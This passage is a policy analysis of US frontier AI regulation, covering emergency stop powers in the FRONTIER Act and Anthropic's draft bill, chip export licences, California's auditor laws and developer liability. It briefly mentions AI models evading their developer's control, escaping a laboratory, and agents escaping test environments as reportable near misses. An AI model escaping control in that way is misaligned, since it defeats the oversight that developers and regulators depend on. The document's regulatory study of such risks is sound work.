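| Who stops the model | Secretary of Commerce | The government, with the extent of its power still under discussion | A federal judge in Washington, if Commerce asks |
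| On what evidence | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination is enough at first | A judgement that the model is unsafe | Foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophic harm |
| Role of the courts | Review final orders afterwards | Hear a company's challenge | Decide before the model has to stop |

A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

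The FRONTIER Act gives the most detailed account of how a stop order would work. The text from the US House of Representatives defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage (not counting a fall in a company's share price), in a single incident. The model must also give help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

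If the Secretary of Commerce preliminarily determines that such a risk is present or impending, the Secretary can issue a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem and be heard first, but the Secretary can skip that step if the danger is too imminent to wait. An order can be narrow, such as restricting the model to certain users or suspending it until the developer adds a particular safeguard. An order also covers modified versions of the model.

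Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1. The developer has until March 11 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both sides use all their time, the decision comes on April 10. The provisional order lapses on April 15 unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order, which requires a written finding with facts and reasons. A final order issued on April 15 would last until July 14. The Secretary could then renew it for 90 days at a time, but each renewal would need a new finding.

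The Secretary has to show at the hearing that adequate evidence supports the order. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, also runs the hearing. Courts can't review a provisional order until a final one is issued, except on constitutional grounds. Once the order is final, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The judge can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, a test that generally favours the agency. The order normally stays in force during the case. A company that violates it faces a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully faces up to ten years in prison.

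A Secretary who wanted to hurt a particular company could suspend its model for up to 45 days and then let the order lapse, without having to defend the evidence in court. The bill limits this by forbidding a second provisional order on the same facts and requiring notice to Congress within three days. Still, 45 days is a long time when a leading model may be out of date within months.

The Senate draft, which John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September, is much less definite. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report of its terms. Developers would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Cruz said the talks concerned biological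 and nuclear threats, while Klobuchar wanted developers to test their models with government experts.

Frontier developers and advocacy groups were giving Senate staff feedback on this text before the public could read it, according to Semafor. According to an undated Newsquawk headline, sources told Punchbowl, a news outlet that covers Congress, that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. The headline is thin evidence of what Anthropic wanted, and it doesn't show that the company weakened the bill.

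### What Anthropic's draft would do

Politico published Anthropic's draft on October 16. Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating the text and said the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models" (Vanguard, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, 2026). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, later said that the draft had gone to a small number of congressional offices that wanted to see what the company's June proposals would look like as a bill.

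Anthropic's draft bill sets a test for blocking a model that is close to the FRONTIER Act's, and both bills would let the government act before any harm occurred. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evaded its developer's control, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Anthropic took the thresholds from California law.

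If Commerce believed that a model met the test, it would have to petition the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours, but could not stop the model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that nobody else in the federal government could suspend a model, whether it was still in development, released or used only in-house.

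Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would also start with no presumption in the government's favour. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, quotes a clause requiring the court to decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. Another requires it to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. The judge would have to agree with the government to uphold an order, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a judge could uphold one because the Secretary's view was reasonable.

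Suppose the Commerce Department learns that a model already on sale can run a dangerous cyberattack by itself. The Secretary could suspend the model the same day under the FRONTIER Act, but under Anthropic's draft it would stay available until a judge ruled. Federal judges can act within hours in an emergency, but Commerce would first have to gather technical evidence strong enough to convince a judge who may never have handled a case about AI.

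### The June suspension

Anthropic had a recent reason to fear giving officials the power to stop a model. On June 12, 2026, the same week it asked Congress to let the government block dangerous models, it suspended access to two of its own models because of US export control restrictions. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to Vanguard's report, the models were the company's most advanced and the government forced the suspension. The administration had already barred Anthropic from the Pentagon in February.

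Export controls were an unusual way to stop a model, because they are normally used to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers, but they let officials act quickly. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the usual law on challenging federal agencies in court, so a company's main recourse is to negotiate with the department that imposed the restriction. Anthropic could offer the models again after 19 days, and no judge had to decide whether they were dangerous.

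It isn't clear that either bill would prevent a repeat. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still be able to restrict a model for another reason, such as keeping American technology from a foreign government. Anthropic's draft appears to restrict other agencies more broadly. But Cimino says that it would not replace the government's "other national security authorities or export controls", which the government used to stop Anthropic's models in June.

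### The argument over Anthropic's draft

The draft angered safety campaigners, partly because they had expected more from Anthropic. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who had co-written the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, called the draft "astonishingly bad". His comment appears with many others in a post on thezvi, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, argued that the bill would make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is under existing law. He objected that Commerce would have to explain why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the court would have to weigh the harm of stopping the model but not the harm of leaving it available. The court would reach this stage only if it accepted that a catastrophe was imminent, which weakens the second objection. Still, a judge told to weigh only the harm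 of an order may hesitate to grant one.

Calvin's other reason was that the draft appeared to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model to prevent a catastrophe. State courts have general powers to order a defendant to stop something harmful, and eight states suing OpenAI had already asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until the company had adequate safeguards. Anthropic's draft might have ended such requests while making the federal replacement difficult to use.

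Hashim thought the draft showed Anthropic's business interests winning out over its safety concerns. Mowshowitz thought the company was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than of the government failing to enforce them against everyone. He also argued that a compromise that might have been acceptable in June made little sense after a summer of incidents, when safety campaigners had more leverage. Alex Bores, a congressional candidate and sponsor of the RAISE Act, likewise asked how Anthropic could still think its June proposals sufficient.

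Cimino answered some of this in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced. He said the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, so courts should apply "a meaningful standard", but he accepted that the standard must not be so high that nobody uses the power. He also pointed to changes made after the summer's incidents, including one that would let a court halt a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release. Mowshowitz agreed that this was a big improvement, since a dangerous model can escape from a laboratory before its release. The FRONTIER Act also covers internal use.

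Cimino compared the proposed procedure with the government's emergency powers over workplaces and chemicals. The comparison partly holds. Under the federal workplace-safety law, the Secretary of Labor also has to ask a court to halt an imminently dangerous practice, although the court can issue a temporary order before the employer has been told. But mining law lets a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger order miners out immediately. Mowshowitz replied that ordinary workplace dangers are a poor guide because a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo, so he would stop the model first and argue about it afterwards.

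The best defence of the draft came from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who did not work for Anthropic and preferred the FRONTIER Act overall. He pointed out that Anthropic's bill was weakest on the emergency shutdown and rule-making, the powers that a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse. Someone who took safety seriously might therefore still want to limit those powers, for example by requiring a judge's approval.

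The events of June make that concern reasonable, but they don't justify every part of the draft. A court can guard against abuse even if it rules after the model stops. Congress could let Commerce suspend a model immediately and require a judge to review the evidence within a few days. The government could then act as fast as Mowshowitz wants, and a company singled out for political reasons would not have to wait up to 45 days for a court hearing. Mowshowitz favours a formal power that companies can quickly challenge.

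Anthropic promised revisions to its bill within days. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told lawmakers its wording on state law was "not precise enough". Cimino said the new version would make clear that states keep an important role in regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model. He offered only to continue discussing the burden of proof in federal court.

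### Who would gain from each stop power

A stop power places no burden on a developer until the government uses it, so it is a much lower barrier to entry than a licence. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could apply to any frontier developer, whatever its revenue. A suspension would hurt a company with one model most, because it would have nothing else to sell. But the most likely targets are the most capable models, which usually belong to incumbents. If Commerce suspended the leading company's newest model for three months, competitors would have that time to catch up.

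On balance, the FRONTIER Act's power to stop a model favours neither incumbents nor entrants. It could favour companies on good terms with the administration, since one official decides which companies to stop and when to lift the order. It would generally not cover models below the compute threshold, which helps some entrants but leaves a gap in the law.

The Senate draft is harder to judge because its terms are not settled. A duty to design products to prevent catastrophe is less specific than a duty to publish a framework, so companies would need lawyers to work out what it required. That would be a fixed cost, so it would be a heavier burden for smaller developers if the law covered them. The power to stop a model would probably have much the same effect as the one in the FRONTIER Act, although letting companies challenge an order promptly in court would reduce the advantage of political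 connections.

Anthropic's draft would make it harder for the government to stop any company's model, including a new entrant's. This does not fit well with David Sacks's accusation that Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules that damage start-ups. A start-up worried about a hostile Commerce Department would prefer this procedure to the FRONTIER Act's. Incumbents would still benefit most, because they have the models the government is most likely to want to stop and the most revenue to lose. Of the three motives for seeking a rule, reducing legal risk best explains this part of the bill.

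Anthropic's draft is only a proposal for now, but if Congress passed it instead of the FRONTIER Act, critics would have a better argument for regulatory capture than Sacks had. They could point to a specific public interest, stopping a dangerous model in time, that Anthropic's draft served less well than the FRONTIER Act. They would still have to show that Anthropic caused Congress to choose its draft.

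### Licences to sell chips to China

American companies already need the Commerce Department's permission to sell advanced AI chips to buyers in China. The department can approve a sale, refuse it or attach conditions. Frontier developers don't usually apply for this permission, but the decisions affect them because their Chinese competitors need the chips.

These licences burden competitors more directly than anything in the safety laws does. If a Chinese developer can't buy the best chips, it has to use worse ones, rent from abroad or train with less compute. American developers, new and old, gain from the weaker competition and perhaps from having more chips available at home. Nvidia loses Chinese customers, so its interests on this issue conflict with those of some of its largest American customers.

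Anthropic has lobbied for strict controls on chip exports. In April 2025, in *Securing America's Compute Advantage*, it supported a Biden-era rule that limited exports to most of the world, and asked the government to tighten parts of the rule and spend more on enforcement. It said smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia told it to stop telling "tall tales". The Trump administration dropped the rule in May. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that one of Anthropic's advisers then opposed a deal to send American AI technology to Gulf states.

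Anthropic says its concern is national security, but it would also profit from weaker Chinese competition, and the public record doesn't show how much each consideration influences its position. OpenAI proposed looser rules in its March 2025 submission to the White House. It wanted to keep different export rules for different groups of countries but let more countries into the most favoured group. That would have kept restrictions on China while giving American companies more places to build and sell.

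Nvidia wanted to sell AI chips to China. On December 3, 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and Republican senators and argued that restrictions had not slowed China's progress. He also said that Chinese buyers would no longer accept deliberately weakened chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). The argument that controls help Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei has some support. Two days after the meeting, shares in Moore Threads, a Chinese chip designer, rose about 500 per cent on their first day of trading in Shanghai.

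The lobbying seems to have worked for a while. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress planned to drop limits on chip exports from the annual defence bill, which Bloomberg called a win for Nvidia. Six senators responded with a bill that would have required the government to refuse licences for more powerful chips for at least 30 months. The administration still agreed that month to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

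Licensing also lets officials bargain over the terms of approval. In August 2025 the White House announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD could sell certain chips in China if they paid the government 15 per cent of the revenue. Such payments do not make the sales safer. If Congress ever required licences for AI models, a future administration might ask developers for similar terms, which rich incumbents could afford more easily than entrants.

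The licences were criticised in 2026. Records released in November showed that Commerce had agreed to let Tencent buy 150,000 chips and Alibaba 75,000. The Pentagon now lists both companies as Chinese military companies. As of May, no approved chips had yet shipped, and Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. They also summarise a New York Times account of an investigation into Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore suspected of smuggling. Commerce agents had worked on the case for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and Commerce later handed the case to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

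Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive made the issue urgent. He resigned in November and returned 11 days later after Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, he conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had never knowingly diverted its technology. He had not found proof that Megaspeed was responsible, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said he had donated $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom. Representative Brian Mast, a Republican who had questioned him in private that week, accused him of "willful blindness", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

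Besides smuggling chips, developers can get round the rules by using them remotely. In his opening statement, Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the hearing, described reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A Commerce rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China. The rule can also apply to chips already installed in those centres.

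Congress had not passed stricter export controls by early December. The Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act had bipartisan support, and House leaders from both parties wanted chip restrictions in the year-end defence bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January. As introduced, the act would give Congress 30 days' notice of certain licences and let it block one by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*), but a president who wanted the sale could veto the resolution. The updated version would instead permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Commerce could then no longer license either, and Nvidia would have to lobby Congress for a new law.

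## Who sets the standards and who pays the auditors

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly require a large developer to follow a safety plan that it wrote itself, including the danger thresholds and the safeguards. A developer can reduce its burden by writing a less demanding plan, so anyone who wants to make these laws stricter, or keep them loose, has to influence the standards for judging a plan and the auditors who apply them.

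### Safety plans that companies write for themselves

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to review its plan once a year and publish any changes within 30 days, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The developer must not lie about the dangers of its models or about whether it is following the plan, so the law punishes a developer more for breaking its plan than for writing a weak one.

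Suppose one developer promises 60 days of testing before each release and another promises 10. If both test for 30 days, only the first has broken the law. A careful developer therefore has a legal reason to promise less than it intends to do, and its lawyers will probably prefer vague wording. Publishing the plans gives developers a reason to promise more, because customers and journalists can compare them, but only if the plans are specific enough.

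The case for this approach is that nobody yet knows which tests will matter in two years. If a legislature wrote one into law, developers might be left running an obsolete test while a new danger went unexamined. But this approach also lets a developer weaken its plan shortly before releasing a model that would have violated the original version, as long as it publishes the change in time.

OpenAI accepts part of the criticism. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and called for democratically accountable standards and independent verification. He also said OpenAI would work with other laboratories on industry-led standards, with or without government support, to complement mandatory rules. If legislators later adopted those standards, the law would be based on the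 developers' draft.

### How developers helped to write Europe's code

Developers have already had that chance in Europe. The EU AI Act sets broad duties for general-purpose models and leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code get a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, and those that refuse must show it some other way.

The European Commission opened the drafting in September 2024 to nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text. Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, criticised these workshops as privileged access in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025). The Commission had a practical reason for the workshops,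 since the developers would have to carry out the measures.

The chairs published three drafts before the final code of July 2025. The third draft made one of the most disputed changes. It moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that every developer of a systemic-risk model must assess to a list of risks it might consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. Developers had wanted a shorter mandatory list, but so had some safety researchers, who thought the code should concentrate on catastrophes, so the change alone doesn't show whose argument persuaded the chairs.

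The final code still asks each developer of a systemic-risk model to write its own safety framework. It also expects outside experts to evaluate the model. The main exceptions are for a model similar to one already shown to be safe and for a developer that looked for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exception is reasonable while few evaluators exist, but it gives developers little reason to help train more.

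OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the rest, especially the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta must still comply with the Act, but it doesn't have to use the code's methods to do so.

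OpenAI, which had signed the code, wrote to California in August 2025 that the code already created requirements similar to many the state was considering. It asked the state to treat developers as compliant with its rules "when they sign onto" the code or a comparable agreement with a federal agency (OpenAI, 2025, quoted by PYMNTS). This would have saved OpenAI from doing similar paperwork twice. But signing a code is much easier than following it, and California would have relied on European officials to catch developers that signed but didn't comply. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed the next month, did not accept a signature on the code as compliance.

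### From the standard to the auditor's report

An audit can fail at several points: writing the standard, approving the auditor, choosing and paying the auditor, deciding what the auditor may see, and receiving the findings. California set rules for much of this process on September 9, 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405.

SB 813 leaves most of the standard-setting to people in the field. Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations", or verifiers, that can show expertise in assessing AI risks. Each applicant proposes its own tests and methods. When the agency decides who qualifies, it must consider existing standards, including those that AI developers have published. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those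 engineers know which tests are feasible, but they could also steer the groups towards tests their employers already run.

California has two levels of approval for AI auditors. Starting January 1, 2029, AB 1405 will bar anyone not registered with the state from auditing compliance with California's AI laws. Verifiers under SB 813 form an optional higher tier. Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom signed an executive order that moved the deadline for the verifiers' criteria up to May 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

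The developer chooses and pays the auditor. SB 813 lets the auditor accept market rates from the company it assesses but forbids any fee that depends on the result. This prevents a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor may still expect to lose next year's contract if its report is harsh.

AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work or taking a job with a client while the audit is under way. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) compares the final version with an earlier one that would also have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months afterwards. Under the final version, an auditor can give a company a favourable report and start negotiating for a job there within days. But the longer ban would have made auditors harder to recruit, since few people are qualified to audit a frontier model and many of them will want to work at a laboratory eventually.

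SB 813 gives verifiers no right to see a model, its training data or the developer's internal records, so they get only the access they can negotiate. AB 1405 at least requires each audit report to describe the limits of the audit, so a reader can learn whether the auditor tested the model. The report goes to the audited company. Verifiers must also send the state annual summaries of their methods and any changes in their funding, but these don't have to include what they found at a particular developer.

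Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, explicitly so in SB 813. A company might still want an audit because a court can consider it after an accident.

The other American proposals fill in these steps differently.

| Law, draft or pledge | Who writes the standard | Who approves the auditor | Is an audit compulsory? | Support from developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developers write the plans; verifiers propose the tests | The state | No | OpenAI |
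| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers write the plans | The law calls for an independent auditor | Yes | OpenAI |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers write the plans, within federal minimum requirements | Commerce licenses the verifiers | Yes, for large developers | OpenAI wants a federal law but did not name this bill |
| Anthropic's draft | Developers and evaluators; Commerce can't set standards | Evaluators certify themselves | Yes | Anthropic |
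| White House accord | The companies that signed | Nobody, in law | No | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia |

The FRONTIER Act gives the government the largest role in approving auditors. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), an Under Secretary of Commerce would set the minimum contents of a safety plan and the rules for licensing verifiers. The developer would still hire its own verifier, as in California.

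The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on September 29 is the weakest arrangement. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to AP's report of the signing, but no court can enforce it. *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, a WilmerHale article on Mondaq, describes the executives as endorsing a federal vision that favours self-regulation over government oversight. A company can sign the accord and still support stricter laws, as OpenAI and Anthropic both say they do, but opponents of those laws can cite the accord when arguing against them.

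OpenAI announced its support for the two California bills on September 9, after both had passed the legislature and on the day Newsom signed them. The announcement may have helped secure his signature, but it came too late to shape the text. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the bills it was now supporting, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. He also said OpenAI had supported Illinois' SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act, but the company's president had helped fund the group that campaigned against the RAISE Act's sponsor.

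Other technology companies opposed the California bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, argued that a separate Californian regime would further fragment regulation while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 partly addresses this concern by requiring the agency to accept audits done for similar requirements elsewhere, where practicable.

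### Private regulators with a government licence

The idea behind SB 813 goes back to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), in which Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private companies to regulate AI.

Under their proposal, the government would set the required results, such as a maximum accident rate for commercial drones. Licensed private regulators would compete to devise ways of achieving them, and every drone company would have to hire one. The government would check the regulators' results and could withdraw the licence of any that fell short. Private regulators could pay engineers more than a government agency can, and replace a bad test without waiting for a new law.

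The proposal depends on measuring results. A government can compare drone regulators by counting their clients' crashes, but it can't rank AI regulators by how many catastrophes they prevented, because it hopes none will happen under any of them. It would have to judge them partly by their methods, which requires much of the expertise that licensing private regulators was supposed to make unnecessary. Near misses, such as agents escaping a test environment, would provide some evidence, provided developers reported them all.

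Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers certified by a licensed private body would get some protection from lawsuits. Ball foresaw that these bodies might ignore developers' failings to keep them as clients. In his plan, the government could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer that body had certified would then lose its legal protection. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid certifiers known to be lenient.

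The first version of SB 813 was close to Ball's plan. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), California's Attorney General would have designated private certifiers for three years at a time, and a court would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, as the bill's source. Legislators later dropped the presumption and the private bodies' power to certify models. Under the bill that passed, the state still approves the experts, but developers have much less reason to use them.

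Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body in 2026. An industry can fund such a body without controlling it. American stockbrokers pay for their own regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, but the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of its rules. A common fund also prevents any single company from punishing a strict inspector by taking its business elsewhere. But if the companies chose the board, they could still weaken the standards together, and new developers would have to meet standards written by their established competitors.

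### When the client pays the auditor

Anthropic's draft bill would let evaluators compete without a licence. Hashim reports that they could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them, or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock, who defended other parts of the draft, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic's head of federal affairs suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the draft's problems. The company had reason to be wary of licensing after the government forced it to suspend two models in June. Officials who license auditors could approve only those likely to be hard on a company they disliked. Congress could guard against that by letting rejected auditors appeal to a court, instead of dropping the licence and leaving nobody able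 to reject bad auditors.

Credit ratings give some support to Bullock's prediction. Companies that sell bonds pay agencies to rate those bonds. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011). As Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults. The federal government officially recognised all three agencies, so recognition did not prevent the decline in quality.

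The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The state already certified the auditors and limited how many factories each could audit, but the factories chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator for two years to test a different arrangement.

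Researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random and paid every auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then returned to some factories unannounced and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories they audited responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones.

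Some auditing firms worked in both groups at once, and they were more honest where the new rules applied. This suggests the main problem was the incentives rather than a few dishonest firms. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together.

A simple condition explains why the package could work. Let B be the future business an auditor gains from a lenient report, q the chance that someone exposes it, and L what the auditor then loses. Leniency pays if:

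B > q × L

Suppose a laboratory's repeat business is worth $2 million to an auditor, losing its licence would cost the auditor $5 million, and lenient audits have a one in five chance of being exposed. The expected loss from leniency is $1 million, which is less than the repeat business is worth, so the auditor gains by being lenient. If the chance of exposure rises to one in two, the expected loss rises to $2.5 million and the auditor does better by being honest. Assigning auditors at random reduces the value of repeat business to almost nothing, which makes honesty the better choice even if inspections are rare. Licensing gives auditors more to lose, but that makes little difference if nobody checks their work.

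### Whether the same remedies would work for AI

AI auditors have already described the pressure that Duflo and colleagues removed. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories in order to keep working with them (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). METR needs the laboratories' cooperation because it has no legal right to enter them.

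The next month, a report that Newsom had commissioned recommended several of Gujarat's remedies. Hadfield was one of the report's four expert advisers. Under its recommendations, the state would license verifiers and consider assigning them to developers instead of letting companies pick their own. The state would also set baseline safety standards for all developers, so companies would no longer be judged mainly by their own plans (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Verifiers would turn those standards into tests, get sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature acts.

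The report recommends funding CalCompute, a public computing service, with a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors. This could work against its other recommendations. A more thorough audit costs more, so it would carry a larger surcharge. If developers still negotiated the size of each audit, they would have another reason to keep it small.

Repeat checks would also be harder than in Gujarat, where an engineer can measure the smoke from a chimney again and see whether the auditor lied. A second evaluator can check whether a laboratory ran the tests it promised or had its security controls switched on. But no instrument can measure whether a model is safe enough to release, so two honest evaluators may disagree, and a lenient one can claim that it used its judgement. The state could start by repeating the checks that have clear answers.

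The other difficulty is that there are few qualified evaluators, so random assignment would keep sending the same ones to the same few laboratories. An evaluator would no longer depend on any one client, but its staff might still hope for a job at one of them. A one-year ban on staff taking jobs with clients, like the one the legislature dropped from AB 1405, would address this but could worsen the shortage.

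Letting developers choose their auditors probably favours incumbents, because an auditor has more to lose by offending a company that will need many large audits than by offending one that may need a single small one. Having the state assign auditors would remove that advantage, and basing fees on the developer's size could keep audits affordable for a company that had just crossed the revenue threshold. A developer that wants its competitors to take precautions should welcome both changes, since it would no longer have to trust an auditor its competitor had picked.

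## Liability and protection from it

If a developer writes a weak safety plan and a lenient auditor approves it, the people its model harms can still sue. A court then decides whether the developer should have done more, so the legislature doesn't have to know in advance which precautions matter. The prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to look for precautions that no statute lists, but also a reason to ask legislatures for protection from liability.

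### What a victim has to prove

The United States has no general statute on who pays when an AI model causes harm, so courts apply ordinary tort law, which is mostly state law. In a negligence case, the victim must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the harm through that failure. California's civil code, for example, makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill", as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains.

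Judge Learned Hand put reasonable care into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A company is careless if it skips a precaution when:

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is the probability of that loss without the precaution (assuming the precaution would prevent it entirely).

Product liability depends more on the product than on the company's conduct. A manufacturer may owe damages if a product's design was unreasonably dangerous or its warnings were inadequate. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against Character.AI, whose chatbot a 14-year-old boy had used before his suicide. An Illinois bill, HB 5044, would define chatbots as products and make their providers strictly liable, even if they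 were careful. The bill is based on a model bill by EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group.

Causation is the hardest part to prove when someone else misuses the model. If a poisoner gets advice from a chatbot, the victims must show that the attack would have failed or done less harm without it, which is difficult if the same information was in a library. The developer can also argue that the crime was the poisoner's choice and that nobody could have expected it. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected claims against makers of the fertiliser used in the Oklahoma City bombing, partly because they could not have foreseen the attack.

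A frontier developer would find it hard to claim it never considered that its models might help someone build a weapon, because California requires it to publish how it assesses that risk. The victims would still have to prove the rest of their case. The family of a school shooting victim is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT advised the shooter on using a firearm and on when to attack, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*.

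### When the damage exceeds what a company can pay

Liability encourages care only if the company expects to pay for the harm. In a hypothetical example, a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and a $400 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the precaution is worth taking. Suppose two companies, one worth $10 billion and the other $1 trillion, each have such a model and would have to pay for any damage it caused.

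| | Worth $10 billion | Worth $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Most the company can lose | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected loss without the precaution | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Cost of the precaution | $400 million | $400 million |
| Cheaper choice for the company | Skip it | Take it |
| Damage left unpaid after a disaster | $90 billion | Nothing |

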